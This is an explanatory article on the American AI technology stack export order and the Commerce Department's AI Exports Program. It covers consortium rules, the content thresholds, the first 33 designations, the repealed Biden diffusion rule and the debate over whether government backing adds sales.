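# The American AI technology stack export order and the American AI Exports Program

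## What the order says and how export packages are chosen

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on July 23, 2025 to promote sales of American artificial intelligence abroad. The Commerce Department carries it out through the American AI Exports Program. Commerce picks groups of companies that together offer a complete set of AI products, and US officials then present those offers to foreign governments and firms. Commerce selected the first 33 offers on November 16, 2026. By then the program had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".

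### The stack and the policy

An AI "stack" is the set of products that have to work together before anyone can use an AI service. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), divides the stack into five layers. The first layer is hardware, which consists of AI chips, servers, storage and networking, along with the cloud services that rent this equipment to customers. The second is data pipelines and labeling systems, which collect and clean data and attach the tags that models learn from. The third is the AI model, the fourth is the security that protects models and systems from theft and tampering, and the fifth is the application, a product for a particular job in a hospital, in a school or on a farm. A health ministry that buys software for drafting patient notes sees only the application, but the software depends on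 the other four layers, which usually come from several suppliers. A full-stack package is an offer that covers all five layers.

Trump's stated policy is to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI that US adversaries develop. The order pursues both aims through wider use of American technology, which its opening section links to stronger alliances and continued US "technological dominance". The order does not name the adversaries, but Commerce later used the list of "countries of concern" in the 2026 defense authorization act, which includes China.

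### Who does what

The Secretary of Commerce selects the packages. The Secretary must first consult the State Department, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the order gives none of them a veto.

Commerce selects the packages, but the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency body chaired by the Secretary of State, coordinates the government's financial help for them. This help can include direct loans, loan and credit guarantees, equity investments, co-financing, political risk insurance (which could cover a foreign government seizing a data center, for instance), feasibility studies and technical assistance. These tools all existed before the order, which cites the statutes of the Export-Import Bank, the US International Development Finance Corporation and the US Trade and Development Agency. The order creates no new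 fund and depends on money Congress has appropriated. A company that Commerce selects must still secure financing from another agency.

The Secretary of State is also responsible for writing a single government strategy for AI exports, studying foreign rules that keep American products out, and helping partner countries adopt regulations under which American systems can operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a separate office within Commerce, still handles export licenses, and every proposal must comply with its rules.

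### From the order to the call for proposals

Trump gave Commerce 90 days to establish the program. Commerce announced it on October 21, 2025, the ninetieth day, according to the *Press Releases* page of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the program. Little beyond the program's name had been settled, and a week later Commerce asked the public 28 questions in a Federal Register notice about how the program should work. It extended the original November 28 deadline after companies asked for more time, and received 238 comments.

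Several of the questions were about matters Commerce had yet to settle, including whether each group should have a lead company, when (if ever) foreign companies should take part, and whether to select many groups or few. Commerce also asked what trouble a group might have in assembling all five layers, and whether to encourage "modularity".

By March 2026, the Department of Commerce (2026) had announced that it would accept two kinds of consortium, its term for a group of companies making a joint offer. A pre-set consortium is a standing group that covers all five layers and needs no particular buyer. An on-demand consortium forms for one foreign deal and supplies only the layers that deal requires. In April, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set out the detailed rules for pre-set consortia. Commerce left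 the rules for on-demand consortia to a later notice.

### Who may take part

A pre-set consortium needs no particular legal form, and Commerce set no minimum or maximum number of members. One member may cover several layers, so under the notice's wording a single company that sold all five could apply alone. The main constraint on membership is that the largest supplier in each layer, by value, must be a member. A company may join several consortia at once.

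Every consortium has one anchor member, the company that files the proposal and is responsible for it. The anchor must have experience selling abroad, be organized under US law, have its principal place of business in the United States, and have no foreign parent at the top of its ownership chain. The American subsidiary of a European or Japanese group therefore cannot lead a consortium, however large its US business.

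Foreign companies may join as ordinary members and may be the main supplier of data systems, security or applications. Commerce applies stricter nationality rules only to hardware and models. The owner of a model's intellectual property must be at least 51 percent owned and controlled by Americans, and no country of concern may own or control it. If a foreign company develops an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, an American company can satisfy the 51 percent rule in its place by handling deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support. A US cloud company could therefore build a package around a French open-weight model but not a Chinese one, because Commerce excludes open-weight models from developers in countries of concern, regardless of who operates them.

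The ban on such companies extends beyond models. A consortium may not include any member, subcontractor or local partner that has its legal home or principal place of business in a country of concern, or in which that country, its companies or its nationals hold a majority interest. The notice is less clear about hardware. Applicants must disclose any hardware-layer product or service that comes from such a company, a requirement that would serve little purpose if the ban already excluded all of them. Most likely, the ban covers the companies taking part in the deal, while parts from further down the supply chain need only be disclosed.

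The nationality rules for hardware and models have one exception. In what the notice calls exceptional cases, Commerce may accept a package in which a foreign company, which it calls a National Champion Enterprise, is the largest hardware supplier, provides the model, or does both. The exception applies only to packages for that company's own country, so a Korean chipmaker could be the largest hardware supplier in a package for South Korea but not in one for Indonesia. The proposal must name the company and explain why including it serves the US national interest, and the Secretary of Commerce must agree after consulting the other agencies.

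### The 51 percent presumption

Trump's order asked applicants only to describe how much of their hardware came from American factories. Commerce added a 51 percent threshold. If US content makes up at least that share of the hardware layer's value, Commerce presumes that the package satisfies the US-content part of its review.

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic for a hardware layer worth $1 billion.

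| Component (invented figures) | Value | US content | US value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $600 million | 40% | $240 million |
| Servers | $250 million | 60% | $150 million |
| Networking | $150 million | 80% | $120 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | 51% | $510 million |

The package meets the 51 percent threshold exactly. Its most expensive component falls well short of 51 percent, but the test applies to the total. If the US content of the chips were 39 percent, the total would drop to $504 million, or 50.4 percent, and the package would lose the presumption.

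Forty percent is a generous assumption for the chips. Commerce defines US content as value that originates in US-based manufacturing: American inputs, American assembly, and American services associated with the manufacturing. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates them, has long done most of its advanced production in Taiwan, though it is adding factories in Arizona. An applicant might argue that American design work is an input or an associated service, but the notice does not settle whether it counts. If only 10 percent of the chips' value counted, the total would be $330 million, or 33 percent. Replacing the servers and networking with entirely American equipment would raise it only to 46 percent. Because chips account for 60 percent of the hardware's cost in this example, the package cannot qualify unless at least about 18 percent of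 their value is American, whatever servers and networking it includes.

The notice states that a package that misses the hardware threshold is "not automatically disqualified", and that meeting the threshold does not guarantee selection. Applicants need only make reasonable efforts to work out the figure, and Commerce may ask for adjustments if it learns that a package falls short. One passage makes this less clear by listing the hardware test among the requirements that only the National Champion exception can lift. But because the test is a presumption, an applicant that misses it probably has to argue its case on other grounds.

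### The decision and what it brings

Commerce decides whether each package is in the "national interest", a broad test with no scoring formula. It considers compliance with the program's rules, the aims of Trump's order, national security risks, and whether the package's cybersecurity matches American standards, and it may weigh these differently from one proposal to the next. The notice also requires applicants to identify their foreign competitors in each target market. The case for a package is generally stronger where buyers already want AI and where American diplomacy could tip a choice between an American supplier and one from a country of concern. A package for a country that is weighing a Chinese offer should therefore do better than one for a country already committed to American suppliers.

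Commerce committed to selecting every proposal that it finds to be in the national interest, with no cap, so applicants do not compete with each other for places. Commerce has a lot of discretion in deciding which proposals meet that standard. Unsuccessful applicants may revise and resubmit.

Designation, the formal name for selection, puts a package on a menu that US officials promote abroad. It can bring any of four benefits:

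- introductions to foreign governments and advocacy on particular deals
- a place at official events
- priority in the review of related export license applications
- priority referral to federal lenders

Officials decide in each case which of these to provide. Designation does not guarantee a license, financing, insurance or any particular form of advocacy, and foreign buyers do not have to choose the package. Commerce may also continue to help rival consortia and companies outside the program.

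The Department of Commerce has described the program more favorably in its publicity than in its legal notice, especially the financing. In March it wrote of "prioritized access" to federal credit programs, and on April 1 the Department of Commerce (2026) promised "facilitated access" to financing tools. The notice, which is the better guide for a company deciding whether to apply, offers a referral, after which each lender applies its own underwriting standards.

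### The first 33 packages

Applications opened on April 1, 2026 and closed on June 30. A week later, the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications and promised a full review of each.

The program changed its name while those reviews were under way. On September 29 Trump signed a separate order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that federal agencies were to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. The new term had no legal definition at the time. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commerce quickly renamed its National AI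 Center, the office that receives the program's proposals, which is now the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some other agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. In the program's name, the new term means the same products that companies had offered as AI in the spring, not the hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities that "superintelligence" means in most technical writing.

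Commerce announced the first designations on November 16. The 33 designated consortia have only 19 anchor members because several companies lead more than one, according to *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS. The 19 include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Armada (2026), a computing infrastructure company in San Francisco, announced its selection the same day.

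Commerce presented the 33 as a first group, which makes up 42 percent of the 78 applications. This share is not an acceptance rate, because the remaining 45 may include some still under review and others that applicants will revise and resubmit.

Commerce took longer than it had planned. It intended to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within 60 calendar days after that. A proposal that arrived on the last day, June 30, would have been decided by around September 19. The announcement came on November 16, about eight weeks after that date and 139 days after the deadline. A company that applied on April 1 could have expected a decision by about June 20, but waited 229 days. These time frames were intentions, and the 60 days begin only once Commerce considers a proposal complete, so some of the delay may have come from applicants who were slow to supply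 missing information. Still, Commerce had said it would consider proposals on a rolling basis, and it announced 33 designations on one day.

Salesforce, the business software company, leads one of the designated consortia. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, described the main parts of its package, which roughly match the five layers as follows.

| Layer | Salesforce's package |
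|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, on US infrastructure |
| Data pipelines | Informatica, for data governance |
| AI models | Salesforce's own xGen models and models from other companies |
| Security | No component named in Stan's account |
| Applications | AI agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform |

Salesforce must have offered something for security, since Commerce requires all five layers. It doesn't make chips, and it offers a cloud service for the hardware layer. The rules allow this because Commerce counts cloud services as part of that layer and has promised to interpret all the layers "expansively". A full-stack package can therefore look much like what a software company already sells. Salesforce said in its announcement that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

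The on-demand route opened for applications on November 30. Its requirements are much lighter, because applicants need only the layers that one deal involves. The Secretary of Commerce also selects these consortia, after consulting the same agencies. Under the March plan, the program identifies a foreign opportunity and companies then form a group to meet it, so an on-demand consortium starts with a possible customer. A pre-set consortium may never find one.

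## The case for spreading American AI abroad

Trump's advisers argue that the country whose AI the rest of the world uses will gain lasting power from it. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which came out on the same day as the order and called for the program, argues that because American companies lead in chips and models, they should sell to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. If they cannot meet the demand, those countries will buy from rivals, which the plan calls "an unforced error". Trump wanted to "get the entire world running on the backbone of American technology", according to VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*, an editorial from the US government's foreign broadcaster.

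### How supporters would measure success

The officials behind this doctrine talk mostly about market share, but they do not all measure it the same way. In July 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI and crypto czar, said that America would have won if its companies held around 80 percent of the AI market in five years. If Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment and AI chips, held 80 percent instead, "we did something very, very wrong", he said in the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted him applying the 80 percent to "global compute", the world's total AI computing power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, also said that "the metric is market share", but suggested measuring it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, according to Axios'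 *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

These measures can give different results. If a ministry in Kenya runs a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips that it rents from Microsoft, America has won that customer when measured by computing power, but China has when measured by whose model produced the tokens.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer the first count, since it earns the same from a chip whichever model runs on it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, published an open letter in July 2026 arguing that open-weight AI is essential to American technological leadership, according to The Business Engineer, a blog by the analyst Gennaro Cuofano. Cuofano thinks Nvidia wants many models to compete while the whole industry keeps depending on its hardware. OpenAI or Anthropic would presumably be less reassured by the Kenyan contract.

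The same disagreement arises over chip sales to China itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected at an Axios event that American chips help Chinese companies build better models, which then take market share from American ones. Krishnan replied that every such sale takes revenue from Huawei and slows its development.

### The argument, step by step

Supporters of spreading American AI abroad argue that countries are choosing their AI suppliers now. AI data centers have become partner governments' leading request to the US International Development Finance Corporation, according to *Tokenpolitik*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Supporters also argue that the choice is costly to reverse, because a buyer trains its engineers on one supplier's tools, writes software for those tools, and builds power and cooling around the supplier's equipment.

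The supplier, meanwhile, collects revenue that pays for the next generation of products. It also gains influence over technical standards, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) lists among the order's benefits. The supplier gains political leverage too, and the best example predates Trump's return to office. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, needed US permission to buy Nvidia chips. After months of negotiation, it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner (Winter-Levy, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, 2025).

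The last step is that if Washington holds back, Chinese suppliers will take the market and all of these advantages with it.

The argument depends on two claims, that countries cannot easily switch suppliers and that Chinese companies have enough to sell. If a country could switch easily, losing a sale this year would matter little, because an American company could win the next one. Most buyers would wait for American products, however slowly Washington approved them, if Chinese companies had little to sell.

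Some critics agree that the exports would make other countries dependent on American technology, but object to that outcome. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the packages as a way to tie partners into dependent technology ecosystems, in a world where either America or China supplies everything. Many governments don't want to depend on either country.

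### The lesson of Huawei's telecom networks

Supporters often have Huawei's mobile networks in mind. Huawei spent the 2000s and 2010s selling cheap, reliable equipment across Africa, Asia and Europe, frequently with loans from Chinese state banks. When the US government began urging other countries to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, many already had its 4G equipment. Early 5G relied on 4G networks, and radios from different makers worked poorly together, so an operator that rejected Huawei's 5G often had to replace its 4G radios too. In 2020 Britain gave its operators until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion that year to help small American carriers replace Chinese equipment, and had to add about $3 billion in 2024.

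The precedent shows that infrastructure choices can be expensive to undo, and that a seller who arrives early with financing has an advantage. It also applies directly to AI, because Huawei already knows the ministries and the national networks in many developing countries. CSIS argues that this lets Huawei sell data centers, cloud services, chips, training and maintenance together. A weaker chip can win a sale if it comes in an affordable package. CSIS names Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Middle East as places where Huawei has been building on these relationships.

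The comparison is weaker in other respects. No American company made complete mobile networks, so the US government asked countries to buy from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung. In AI, American companies are the incumbents and Huawei is the challenger. AI buyers also get to choose a new supplier sooner, because radio equipment can last a decade, while large cloud companies write off their servers in about five or six years and often want newer chips before then. And a mobile network has to be built in the country it serves, but a hospital in Nairobi can use a model that runs in Frankfurt. G42's removal of its Huawei equipment suggests that even a large customer can switch suppliers within months if the alternative is good enough, though G42 had an unusual amount of money to spend.

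### The rule Trump rejected

The Biden administration also wanted the world to use American AI, but it expected to gain more by rationing the chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips. Countries under US arms embargoes, such as China, remained effectively shut out. The middle group contained everyone else, about 150 countries by Brookings' count, including Israel, India, Switzerland and Poland.

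The rule capped the middle group's imports, measured in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the rule was written, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limits below come from *The Parting Blow*, a summary of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Dividing them by 15,800 converts them into numbers of H100s.

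| What the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| A small buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| An approved local data center company, in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Small orders and purchases by approved companies did not count toward the national cap, so a single trusted company that met American security conditions could install over six times as many chips as its country's basic allowance. A government that reached an agreement with Washington could also double its cap. American cloud companies could build in most of the world under one approval. But according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), they had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and at least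 75 percent in the United States and favored allies combined, and they could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country.

Biden's officials thought there was little risk that China would fill the gap. As of January 2025, Winter-Levy reported, Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced chips. The officials reasoned that while China could not meet its own demand, Washington could insist on security terms. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, arguing that its caps and paperwork would drive most of the world to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent.

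The Trump administration sided with the companies. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic, and would stymie American innovation". Sacks complained that under Biden "diffusion was really seen as a dirty word", and argued that diffusion is how technology companies win.

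Repealing the Biden rule took another 18 months. Commerce sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware described one set of the Trump administration's draft rules as more restrictive than Biden's. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, noted in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the old rule was still legally in effect. Commerce rescinded it on November 19, 2026, in a regulation that also added new controls on chips. A few provisions survived, including an exception for companies that need the chips for manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

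Because Commerce never enforced the caps, nobody found out whether they would have driven buyers to China. Both sides' forecasts remain untested.

### Chips

The claim that buyers get locked in is most convincing for chips, mainly because of software. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades building CUDA, the programming tools that developers use to run calculations on its chips. CUDA includes finely tuned code for the operations that AI models perform most and for passing data among thousands of chips. Engineers learn it at university, and much free AI software is written for it.

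A company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to use Huawei's toolkit, CANN. Ordinary programs written in PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, may need few changes, because PyTorch sits above the chip and translates instructions for it. But engineers have to rewrite custom code, tune it until it runs fast enough, and check that the model still gives the right answers, which can take months at a firm training large models. A ministry that rents a finished chatbot may have no work to do, since the cloud company handles the chips.

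Lock-in exists, but it mainly affects developers and data center operators. The largest of them can escape it by designing their own chips, as Google does to train its Gemini models. AI coding tools are probably making it easier for smaller companies to switch too.

Huawei's ability to replace American suppliers abroad is much more doubtful. In June 2025, Sacks estimated that Nvidia was a year and a half to two years ahead of Huawei, in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Huawei's chips still trailed Nvidia's best and the company was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) noted the company's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up". Huawei can still export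 some chips for political reasons or to win an important customer, but each one it exports leaves one fewer for buyers in China.

Washington has also made Huawei's chips riskier to buy. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule, Commerce warned companies that using certain Ascend chips could violate US export controls and lead to fines or imprisonment, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Whatever the chips' price, a foreign bank that does business in New York would have to take the warning seriously.

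Supporters can point to China as a place where American restrictions helped Huawei. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That is a company's claim about its own sales, but it is consistent with the doctrine. China is an unusual market, though, because unlike Egypt it has a chipmaker such as Huawei to protect. Beijing had told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and Huawei was selling at home with its government's support.

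### Models

There is no such shortage of Chinese models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and each additional copy costs its developer almost nothing. CSIS reports that recent Chinese models perform about as well as the leading American ones on some important tests and cost less per token.

CSIS adds that many American companies have begun experimenting with Chinese models, but the models' worldwide spread is hard to measure. A download count includes people who try a model once, and it counts a copy that may serve thousands of users as a single download. Traffic figures from a service that offers many models cover only that service's customers. A company that runs a model on its own servers need not report its use to anyone, which makes Krishnan's proposed measure, tokens, hard to count. Axios noted that Chinese usage would be especially hard to track.

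The evidence for Chinese supply is therefore much stronger for models than for chips, but the evidence that users become locked in to those models is much weaker. Many services accept requests in the same format, so a developer can often switch models by changing a web address and a name, then testing the results. theCUBE's *Max Kan, SemiAnalysis*, an interview with an analyst at a chip research firm, also says that switching is easy, so customers go to whichever model is best. Switching is harder for a company that has retrained a model on its own data and built its products around how the model behaves, or for an agency that must recertify every change. A company that is still experimenting with a Chinese model, as many American ones are, can probably drop it easily.

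An open-weight model also gives its developer less power over the user. The developer earns nothing from a copy that someone runs on their own servers and cannot switch that copy off. Influence over habits and standards is more likely to last. CSIS cites RAND, another think tank, which argues that open models shape how programmers learn and what they build.

This leaves a gap in the doctrine, because buyers are most tied to their supplier in chips, where China has little to spare for export, and can switch most easily in models, which China can supply to the world.

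Supporters reply that models matter less than the equipment they run on. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that America will stay dominant as long as it controls the data centers, cloud services, servers and undersea cables that AI depends on. CSIS observed that American companies trying out Chinese models were running them on American platforms. On this view, the Kenyan ministry is still an American customer, and Washington should worry only if the ministry leaves American data centers. This argument strongly supports exporting chips and cloud services, but it gives little reason to insist that the program's packages also include an American model.

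Huawei could also connect the two layers by selling data centers with free Chinese models already tuned to run on its Ascend chips. The models would help sell the hardware, and the hardware would be hard to replace. This depends on Huawei having chips to sell. It plans to release two new chips in 2027, in the first and third quarters, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

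## Whether government backing adds sales, and whether buyers want the package

Even if wider use of American AI brings all the advantages its supporters expect, the program achieves little unless it leads to sales that companies would not have made without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, share the goal and call the strategic logic "sound", but they argue that Commerce may claim credit for deals American companies would have closed anyway, while doing little to attract foreign governments. They want the administration to treat the program as economic statecraft, which in practice would mean spending federal money and diplomatic effort where it might change a foreign government's choice.

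American companies were selling AI abroad long before the Commerce Department designated any export packages. By 2025 they accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States and ran over a quarter of those data centers, according to *America's AI Exports Program*, a set of proposals from the Washington think tank IFP. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, questioned whether companies with such good access to foreign customers need the program.

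Applicants choose their own target countries, and little in the rules steers them toward harder markets. Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, a critique on a policy blog, predicted that profit would draw consortia to easy markets "where deals would happen anyway", and that politics would favor deals that officials and well-placed companies already wanted. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) summarized the criteria for designation, which do not include whether a sale depends on federal help. The closest requirement is that applicants identify their foreign competitors, which at least tells Commerce where an American company might lose a sale.

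IFP recommends concentrating financing on countries such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, where American and Chinese companies are competing for influence, and not subsidizing sales in the European Union or the Gulf. In *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), CNAS, another Washington think tank, similarly urged Commerce to reserve public money for strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver. IFP also wants smaller packages for countries that have no use for a whole data center. It would judge the program by how quickly data centers open, how much customers use them and whether they renew their contracts, because a large announced investment means little if the data center goes unused.

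William Kimmitt, the under secretary whose agency runs the program, said in March 2026 that continued American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI", according to the Department of Commerce. Other supporters concede part of the criticism. The Washington Examiner op-ed *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argued that federal financing and diplomacy can improve an offer considerably but cannot replace a company's own work in a market. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* called for more funding and stronger incentives to take part.

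Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, offers a different defense in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*. He argues that many governments buy AI badly on their own. Some want to train frontier models on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and others insist on running models domestically despite record electricity prices. If American officials steered them toward something more useful, the program could improve purchases that would have happened anyway. That is plausible, but a buyer has reason to be wary of advice from the seller's government on what to buy.

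### When a sale counts as added

A sale counts as added only if the buyer would not have chosen the American offer without federal help. Nobody can observe the same deal both ways, so a credible estimate has to compare similar bids that did and did not receive help.

Suppose, with invented figures, that American companies bid for ten contracts worth $100 million each. They would win six on their own and seven with the government's support. Officials could truthfully report that they backed $700 million in winning bids, but their support added only $100 million in sales. Support can also make a deal bigger or bring it forward, in which case only the increase in size or the time gained counts as its effect.

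On October 22, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that its Advocacy Center, which lobbies foreign buyers on behalf of American bidders, had secured more than $383 billion in deals since Trump returned to office, compared with $73.4 billion in the same period under Biden (*Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals*, 2026). The new total includes 216 signed contracts and $322.6 billion in US export content.

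This is good evidence that companies with government support signed a lot of business, but it doesn't show how much of that business they would have lost without the support. A company may well ask for help on a deal it already expects to win, and that win would still count toward the total. The fivefold rise could reflect more energetic advocacy, but it could also come from a few very large orders or from companies bringing more of their deals to the Advocacy Center. The critics therefore have a strong case against the headline number. Their case against advocacy itself is much weaker, because if only a seventh of the $383 billion were added sales, as in the invented example, that would still be about $55 billion, a very good return on officials' time.

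The $383 billion figure covers exports of all kinds, so it can't be used to judge the AI program in particular. None of it can be a result of designation, because Commerce published the figure 25 days before designating the first packages.

The same caution applies to a statistic that IFP cites in favor of export promotion. According to the US Trade and Development Agency's audited data, each dollar it spent in fiscal year 2024 generated $231 in exports. An audit can confirm that the exports took place, but it is much harder to show that they wouldn't have happened without the agency's spending.

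### Loans and insurance

The government could most plausibly add sales through financing, because some buyers cannot pay without a loan. The Export-Import Bank, or EXIM, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees their loans, now runs an ExportSI Initiative to provide it. EXIM usually limits its support according to how much of an export is American, a serious obstacle for servers full of Taiwanese-made chips. The initiative's main concession is to count some of the foreign content too, for technology that Commerce has designated. In EXIM's own illustration, this adds more than $80 million in support, about a third more than the implied $240 million or so under the ordinary rules. EXIM also accepts a simple statement from the exporter instead of detailed certification of where everything came from.

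A company cannot get those terms from a private bank, so they are probably the benefit most likely to change a buyer's decision. But EXIM still requires a reasonable assurance of repayment, which is easiest to get from customers who could borrow elsewhere, and the customers who most need the loan look riskiest. NYU DRI's *America's AI Export Strategy*, which broadly supports the program, criticizes American export financing as too cautious.

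The public funding is also small compared with what the industry spends. IFP put the authorized funding of EXIM and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) at about $305 billion over six years, and expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Spread evenly, the public funding is about $51 billion a year, or 8 percent of the companies' 2026 investment, and it must also cover power plants, railways and the agencies' other projects. AI may have to compete with energy and critical minerals for EXIM's money. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reported that the White House wanted the AI program to draw on more than $100 billion in unused EXIM lending capacity, but IFP noted that EXIM's leaders had signaled plans to put up to all of the bank's remaining $100 billion into those two sectors.

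These figures are financing capacity, not commitments to AI. EXIM's description of its initiative lists no completed transaction, and neither EXIM nor the DFC appears to have announced financing for a designated package by early December 2026. Commerce does not appear to have credited any sale to a designated package either. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement under which Qatar may buy tens of billions of dollars of American chips, but that is a deal with Qatar's government. The designations were less than three weeks old, and large AI projects take months or years to negotiate, so the lack of sales is not yet a sign of failure.

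### What companies asked for

Companies were unhappy with the program's start in October 2025. One industry source called it "extremely underwhelming" in Axios' *Trump's AI exports program stumbles out of the gate* (2025). Joseph Hoefer, whose firm lobbies for technology companies, said the administration was leaving too much for industry to work out.

The comments Commerce collected that autumn were more constructive, and several dealt with the requirement to offer all five layers. CNAS asked for modular eligibility, so that a company could take part without assembling an entire stack, and wanted the program to draw in a broad range of American AI companies. The requirement is hardest on small companies. A startup that makes software for reading X-rays has no chips or data centers to offer, so it has to persuade a larger company to include it, probably on the larger company's terms. IFP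 objected that a large company such as Microsoft can supply a full package without partners, and that forcing it into a consortium would only create confusion about who leads and who bears the costs.

Other requests concerned foreign partners and the definition of the stack. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, reported in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) that many governments were asking whether their own companies' chips, models or applications could be included. It pointed out that American companies already work with foreign ones when doing so makes them more competitive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *AI Exports Program Comments*, proposed certifying trusted foreign partners, based partly on whether they follow compatible export controls. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, wanted the stack to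 include older kinds of chips, chipmaking technology and energy systems.

The rules of April 2026 and the on-demand route met some of these requests.

| Request | Who made it | What Commerce did |
|---|---|---|
| Accept offers with fewer than five layers | CNAS | Refused for pre-set consortia, agreed for on-demand ones |
| Let one American company apply alone | IFP | Allowed, if the company covers all five layers |
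| Count American-run cloud services | IFP | Agreed |
| Admit foreign companies | ITIF, SEMI, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Agreed, with limits on hardware and models |
| Widen the definition of the stack | SEMI | Kept five layers, but promised to interpret them broadly |
| Concentrate on contested markets | IFP, CNAS | Left the choice of markets to applicants |
| Speed up export licensing | SEMI | Offered priority review, with no guarantee of a license |
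| Add tax incentives | SEMI | Did not include them among the benefits |

The on-demand route is the most important concession for small companies. It also makes added sales easier to identify, because it begins with a particular foreign deal and officials can ask who else is bidding. But a small company still has to find a deal. A place in a standing package would spare it the search, though it depends on an anchor member to get that place.

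### What buyers want

Most of the comments came from sellers and their advisers. Foreign governments often want what they call AI sovereignty, which a complete American package is poorly suited to provide. The term has no settled meaning. Britain's AI minister defined it as "the ability of the state to have strategic leverage" over access to the technology, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Honduras has spoken of national ownership and "technological independence". In February 2026 delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms, which no country is close to achieving.

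Control over data is the easiest of these demands for an American company to satisfy. It can build a data center inside the buyer's borders or offer confidential computing, in which hardware protects data during processing so that even the cloud company cannot read it. At least two American cloud companies already sell this in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, though CNAS warns that the extra cost makes it too expensive for some. Keeping all data in one country also carries risks. Iranian strikes took down two of the three data centers in Amazon's United Arab Emirates cloud region, and Emirati rules on where data must stay limited how much work the company could move abroad. Banks and payment services suffered severe outages.

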